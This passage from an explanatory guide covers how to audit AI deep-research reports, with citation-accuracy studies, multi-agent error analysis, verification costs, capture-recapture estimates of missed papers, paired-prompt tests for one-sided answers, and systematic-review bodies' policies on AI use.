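Four of the seven citations are correct, so citation accuracy is 57%. None of the listed sources supports statement 3, so that claim is in doubt. Statement 6 may be sound, because a different listed source supports it, but the tool cited the wrong paper. A reader who opens only the cited paper can't tell these cases apart.

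The results date from 27 August 2025, and companies have since changed these products.

| Product | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements with no supporting source | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
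| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40–80%. The lower end appears to come from Gemini, which scores 40.3% in their text but 50.3% in their results table. GPT-5's ordinary web search falls below the range.

The figures for unsupported statements are less reliable. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, of which 58% were correct, yet almost none of their relevant statements had a supporting source. Both can be true only if nearly all the correct citations belonged to statements the audit had classed as irrelevant. The audit also excluded the roughly 15% of web addresses it could not open, some of them paywalled, so a statement whose only source was one of these could count as unsupported. GPT-5's judgements of support agreed moderately with human ones, with a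 correlation of 0.62. The large differences between products are more convincing than any exact percentage.

The debate questions leaned towards one answer, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it included statements on both sides. One contrary sentence was enough to pass, yet every product in the table failed on more than half of the questions. GPT-5's deep-research tool gave one-sided answers even when the team asked about the same issue from opposite directions. This may be partly because the tools follow the wording of the question, and answering a "why" question means giving reasons for one side. The reader still gets a one-sided answer, and checking the citations one by one would not reveal that.

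### Medical answers and newer tests

Medical answers had similar problems. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used a language model to split answers to health questions into statements and compare them with the cited sources, and doctors independently checked the results. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. The second figure is higher because an answer with more statements is more likely to include at least one that is unsupported. These models are out of date, but that still applies to any long answer.

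In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues examined where such errors arise. They tested three open-source deep-research systems in which one AI agent summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a main agent assembles the report. They sampled up to about 200 sentences from each agent and compared them with the text that agent had received. They counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes.

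Agents that dealt with one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In MS-Agent, the agent that summarised single pages made mistakes in 0.9% of its sentences, although it ran on the smallest of the system's models. The agents that wrote notes and chapters from several sources made mistakes in 47% and 62% of their sentences, respectively. In another system, Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single documents had problems, compared with 62% of the summaries that combined all the results of a search. The automated judge agreed with people on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the exact rates are uncertain, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain such large differences.

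In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the main agent. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues then told the main agent to avoid uncited information and gave it raw extracts instead of written notes. These changes raised the share of claims that their citations supported by about 5%. Merging many documents therefore remains risky, even when a tool has summarised each one well.

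### What checking costs researchers

Researchers who use AI for literature reviews already do much of this checking by hand. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues interviewed eight of these researchers for *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025). The eight came from computer science, biology, English and political science, and none trusted a model to write a review on its own. "I wish I could trust it, but I can't," said a biologist who used the tools daily.

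They described having to check the results at every stage. After a search, they looked up the titles in Google Scholar and checked that the papers fitted their subject. After the model summarised the papers, they compared the summaries with the PDFs. After it redrafted their text, they had to check again in case a citation had moved to a different claim or the meaning had changed. Several used different products for searching, checking and writing. Some also split the work across several chats to keep old text from influencing new answers, but then had no unified record of what they had checked.

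Eight people who already use AI can't show how common these habits are, and Nogueira and colleagues did not measure how long they take. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports how long researchers spent evaluating and fact-checking language models' answers to background questions from systematic reviews. They spent 10 to 30 minutes per review in one set and 15 to 60 minutes in another, although the models had answered within seconds.

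A long report takes much longer to check. In the DeepTRACE audit, GPT-5's deep-research reports averaged about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 statement-source pairs. At two minutes per pair, a full check would take more than six and a half hours. That is less than the 13 and 15 hours two reviewers spent searching for papers on dental implants, but it removes much of the apparent time saving.

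### Why a table is easier to check

One way to reduce the work is to ask for a table before asking for prose, with one row per paper, an exact quotation and its page number. For the classroom question, with both papers invented, it might look like this:

| Paper | Quotation | Page | Result without purifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind and Osei (2021) | "Reading scores rose by six points in classrooms with purifiers." | 9 | Also rose by six points |
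| Marek (2023) | "Mathematics scores rose by three points in the purifier group." | 14 | No change |

A sentence may combine findings from five papers and put all five citations at the end, so the reader has to work out which paper supports which part. In the table, each row contains one claim about one paper, with a page number to check. A missing detail leaves an empty cell, whereas in prose the reader could overlook it. The last column shows the problem with Lind and Osei, which the quotation alone did not. A reader still has to check that column against the paper, since a model can fill it in wrongly.

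The evidence favours this approach, though none of these studies compared how long people take to check a table and to check prose. Hirsch and colleagues found far fewer mistakes when an agent worked on a single document. The biologist quoted by Nogueira and colleagues preferred tables for listing hypotheses, and another participant valued NotebookLM because it linked to the relevant passage in the paper. In the Spanish-plume test, two of the three tools copied every quotation exactly.

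Rows also make it easy to check a random sample. If 10% of the rows are wrong, the chance that 20 randomly chosen rows all turn out to be correct is:

$$(1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 0.12$$

Twenty correct rows are fairly good evidence that fewer than one in ten of all the rows are wrong, but they can't guarantee that any other row is correct, so the claims that matter most to the user's argument still need individual checks. Once the rows are correct, the user can check a sentence such as "most trials found a benefit" by counting the rows that report one.

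### Errors that pass every check

A citation can pass all four checks even if the cited paper is wrong, as are the articles that describe the Spanish plume as moist. An earlier paper can also pass on a false reference. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fabrications to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later removed the reference. Ansari suspects a language model learned the reference in training, but someone could also have copied it from the preprint.

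For an important claim, the reader has to follow the citations back to the primary source, the paper that first reported the finding. If 20 papers state that purifiers remove 90% of classroom dust, and all 20 cite the same manufacturer's test, a report could cite every paper accurately and still have only one piece of evidence for the claim.

A report can also give a true finding the wrong weight. It might give one sentence to a trial in 200 schools that found no benefit and three paragraphs to a pilot study of 12 pupils that found a large one, even if every statement is correct and every quotation exact. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats a source's adequacy for the reader's purpose as a separate question, which depends on things like the study's design, its age and the people it covered. A column for the number of participants would show the difference in size, but the reader would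 still have to decide how much each study should count.

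## Checking what is missing and whether the account leans

All four checks start from a reference in the report, so they cannot find papers the report leaves out. Finding those papers requires an outside source, such as an expert's reading list or a separate search.

### Looking for papers known to matter

The quickest test is whether the tool finds papers the user already knows are important. Someone new to a subject can get five or ten titles from a textbook, a recent review or a colleague before running the search. The prompt shouldn't mention them, since the tool could then look them up directly.

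*AI-Assisted Literature Work*, a workshop by M. E. Karim from the UBC School of Population and Public Health, includes such a test. Karim asked four deep-research tools for every peer-reviewed paper since 2009 that compared machine learning with high-dimensional propensity scores, a statistical method for making fairer comparisons between groups of patients. The prompt told them not to omit any relevant study. Karim then checked the results for 14 standard papers.

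| Tool | Entries listed | Standard papers found (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 80 | 14 |
| Gemini | about 17 | 11 |
| ChatGPT | 11 | 9 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 7 |

Claude's list was by far the longest and had the most confirmed citation errors. The workshop materials don't name the model versions, and four of the 14 papers were Karim's own, so the scores are a poor guide to which product is best. They do show that telling a tool to be exhaustive doesn't make its search exhaustive.

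A missing paper is more informative than a perfect score. A tool with a recall of 80% would find all of ten randomly chosen papers about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), and well-known papers are easier to find than random ones. Including older or little-cited papers makes the test harder, and including papers from both sides of a dispute means it can also detect a lean. If a tool finds all five trials that reported a benefit from purifiers but only one of five that reported none, its search was probably uneven.

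### Following citations and searching a second database

The papers a tool found can lead to ones it missed. Their reference lists contain earlier work, and an index such as Google Scholar shows which later papers cite them. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* covers both methods, along with searching for similar articles and asking experts.

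Following citations can turn up papers that a text search handles badly. Ewald et al. (2022) examined 265 references that were in databases but that searches had failed to find. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references that the searches found, and 28% dated from before 1991, compared with 17%. A search can't match words in a missing abstract, but another paper's reference list can still lead to the work.

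Citation trails can also miss papers. They favour much-cited work, and if two groups of researchers ignore each other's work, a trail that starts in one group may never reach the other. Searching a subject database, such as PubMed for medicine or ERIC for education, doesn't depend on who cites whom. For the classroom question, the user might combine "air purifier", "air cleaner" and "air filtration" with "school", and leave out "improve".

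Ewald et al. found that searching at least two databases improved recall. Switching to another AI product may not have the same effect, because many of these products search the same records. Tay points out that Undermind, Elicit and Consensus all depend on free data from sources such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.

Since results vary from run to run, repeating the same search also finds new papers. When further runs add nothing relevant, the user has probably found most of what that tool can find with that prompt, though that may be much less than the whole literature.

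### Estimating how many papers are missing

Two overlapping searches can also give a rough estimate of how many papers both missed. Ecologists developed the method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group. If half of the second group are marked, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

For papers, one search serves as the first catch and another as the second:

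$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of relevant papers that each search found, $m$ is the number found by both, and $N$ is the estimated total. If one search finds 40 papers, another finds 30, and they share 20:

$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

The first search found 40 papers, including 20 of the 30 that the second search found, or two thirds. If the first search also found two thirds of the whole literature, there are 60 papers in total. The two searches together found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different papers, so about ten are missing.

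Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature*, applied this method to trials published in *Diabetic Medicine* between 1984 and 1994. They compared a search of the Medline database with a hand search of the journal, and estimated that both searches had missed two trials (95% confidence interval 0 to 6) out of a total of 160. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* reports a similar result for a review of quality measures in trauma care, which included 40 articles and had missed an estimated three.

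The simple formula is biased when the numbers are small, so Spoor and colleagues recommend a version by the statistician Chapman:

$$N = \frac{(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)}{m + 1} - 1 = \frac{41 \times 31}{21} - 1 \approx 59.5$$

They also give its variance, from which the user can work out a margin of error:

$$\text{Var}(N) = \frac{(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)(n_1 - m)(n_2 - m)}{(m + 1)^2(m + 2)} \approx 26$$

The square root is about 5.1, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 50 to 70 papers. The user has already seen 50, so anywhere from none to about 20 could be missing.

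### Why the estimate is often too low

The formula assumes that a paper found by the first search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Spoor and colleagues warn that when this assumption fails and the searches tend to find the same papers, the estimate is too low.

The assumption fails badly when AI tools share an index or a paywall. Suppose 100 relevant papers exist, but two tools can reach only the same 60. One finds 40 of them and the other finds 30. If they choose independently within the 60, they will share about 20, and the formula will again give a total of 60. The tools have found about 50 different papers between them, so the user will think ten are missing when the true number is 50. The formula estimates only the number of papers that both tools can reach.

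A shared bias toward famous papers has a similar effect because it increases the overlap. Two runs of the same tool are therefore an especially poor choice. Pairing an AI search with a hand-built search of a subject database is better, though both may still miss the same obscure work.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. Irrelevant papers inflate $n_1$ and $n_2$ but rarely appear in both lists, so the user should remove them first. If ten of the first search's 40 papers were irrelevant and none were among the 20 shared papers, the estimate would fall from 60 to 45. The overlap also looks too small if the user counts a preprint and its published version as different papers, or chooses two searches that cover largely separate subjects.

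Both published examples used conventional searches rather than AI tools. Spoor and colleagues also had no independent count of the trials to check their estimate against. When the searches use AI tools, a large estimate of missing papers is a good reason to keep searching, but a small one is weak evidence that the search is complete.

### A paired-prompt test for lean

Even a fairly complete set of papers can produce a slanted account, and users can test for this by changing the wording. For the classroom question, three suitable prompts are:

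- **Neutral:** "What effect do air purifiers in classrooms have on test scores?"
- **For:** "I think air purifiers in classrooms raise test scores. What does the research show?"
- **Against:** "I think air purifiers in classrooms don't raise test scores. What does the research show?"

"Find evidence that air purifiers work" would be a bad test prompt, because a tool that returned only favourable studies would be following instructions.

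The user runs each prompt at least three times. Each run starts in a new chat with any memory feature turned off, because earlier prompts can influence the answer. In Karim's workshop, a model asked in a new chat how three papers used a statistical method gave only a surface summary. When the previous prompt had suggested a theoretical link between the papers, the model gave an expert-sounding answer built on that link.

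Next, the user compares the source lists, for example with the Jaccard index, and sorts the conclusions into categories such as "benefit" and "unclear". Ideally, a person who can't see the prompts does the sorting. A difference between wordings counts only if it is larger than the difference between repeats of the same wording. These invented results come from nine reports:

| Reports compared | Average overlap of sources | Pairs with the same conclusion |
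|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 30% | 7 of 9 |
| "For" and "against" | 28% | 3 of 9 |

The source lists differ almost as much between repeats of the same prompt as between opposite wordings, so there is little sign that the wording changed the search. The conclusions differ far more between opposite wordings than between repeats, which suggests that any lean arose when the model judged or summarised the papers. The user could then test this by supplying the same papers in every prompt.

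Even if all three "for" reports found a benefit and two of the three "against" reports called the evidence unclear, the difference could easily be luck. If wording had no effect, both unclear reports would still fall in the "against" group 20% of the time. With six runs of each wording and the same proportions, the chance would be 3%.

The test also can't detect a lean that appears with every wording. All nine reports might agree because the tool missed the same unfavourable trials each time. Comparing the reports with a list of known papers from both sides is a better way to check for this.

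### How far researchers have tested the procedure

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but apparently not all of it as a check on a deep-research report. Nobody knows how often it would detect a real lean or raise a false alarm. In the slides *Critiquing and evaluating this new generation of LLM-based evidence synthesis tools*, Thomas recommends checking whether a tool gives the same results each time and whether minor changes to the input alter them substantially, but gives no detailed method and no results.

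In the closest experiment, by Yun and colleagues, opposite questions about the same trial abstracts lowered agreement by about four percentage points compared with repeated questions. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small takes about 1,700 independent pairs of each kind. A test with nine reports can therefore detect only a very large lean, and finding no difference doesn't prove that a tool is neutral. If the test does suggest a lean, the user can ask the tool to search for counter-evidence, although that instruction made one model less accurate.

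### What review organisations recommend

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (CEE), which between them publish systematic reviews on health care, social policy and the environment, allow authors to use AI under conditions set out in a joint position (Flemyng et al., 2025). Authors remain responsible for the whole review and must be able to show that AI won't compromise its rigour or integrity. People must oversee the use of AI. Authors must also report the name, version, date, purpose and limitations of any AI tool that makes or suggests judgements, such as which studies to include, and their reasons for trusting it. They generally don't need to report AI help with spelling or grammar.

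The four organisations support the aims of a more detailed set of recommendations, Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE). Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* traces its development from a first version in September 2024 to three papers on good practice, building and evaluating tools, and selecting and using them. RAISE was still in use in October 2026, when Cochrane's *A framework for selecting and using AI tools* introduced reviewers to its checklist for choosing a tool.

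According to Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, RAISE currently rates every tool based on a large language model "proceed with mitigations". Reviewers must either verify the tool's output or validate the tool within their own review. Thomas and Hair describe verification as checking that the output itself is correct, for example when a model has translated a search query for another database. Validation means testing whether the tool performs well enough on this particular review, and they recommend it for screening papers and extracting data.

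Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* summarises the April 2026 version stage by stage. It describes AI search as suitable for exploring a subject or supplementing a traditional search, but language models as unacceptable for combining numerical results across studies. Nested Knowledge sells review software and describes its summary as incomplete, so reviewers should check the original. Thomas and Hair make a related point in their slides, "Summarisation is not synthesis". A synthesis also has to establish whether the studies can validly be combined and how far the result depends on the choices made.

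Reviewers haven't agreed on how accurate a tool must be. Cochrane has set limits for one project, CESAR, which is testing AI tools on about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Flemyng reports that the project will stop using a tool for screening if it keeps less than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is below 95%. For data extraction, it will stop if more than 3% of items contain major errors. The screening limits apply to papers that a search has already found, so a tool that meets them could still search poorly.

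### Orientation or finished reviews

These rules fit Tay's view that AI reports are best for getting oriented before reading the papers. Karim similarly treats deep research as an addition to a documented search, not a substitute for one. None of the four reports in Karim's test listed its database queries, search dates and inclusion rules, so another researcher couldn't have repeated the search or judged what it had excluded. Thomas adds that such reports may look like research but don't appraise the quality of studies. They also mix systematic reviews with the primary papers those reviews cover. A report that cites a review and three trials from it can appear to have four independent pieces of evidence when it has only three.

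The strongest case for using AI more widely starts from the faults of human reviews. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) notes that a systematic review often takes more than a year, by which time some of its evidence may be out of date. It cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract contain errors, though most are minor. According to Flemyng et al., a single person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. If nobody has reviewed a question recently, the realistic alternative to an AI-assisted review may be an old review or none.

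AI could reduce some of these errors if reviewers used it in addition to people. If a person misses 13% of relevant studies, an AI screener misses 20%, and the team keeps every paper that either one selects, their combined loss could be as low as:

$$0.13 \times 0.20 = 0.026 = 2.6\%$$

This figure assumes that their mistakes are independent, an assumption that can also make a capture–recapture estimate wrong. If both reject the same vaguely written abstracts, the team will lose more than 2.6%. The team will also have more irrelevant papers to read.

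The case for replacing a human search is much weaker. The early version of Elicit that Lau and Golder tested missed most of the known studies, though newer tools may miss fewer. Tahmasebi and colleagues argue that reviewers need continuously updated evidence from real reviews, so the CESAR study can add new tools and drop poor ones as it runs.
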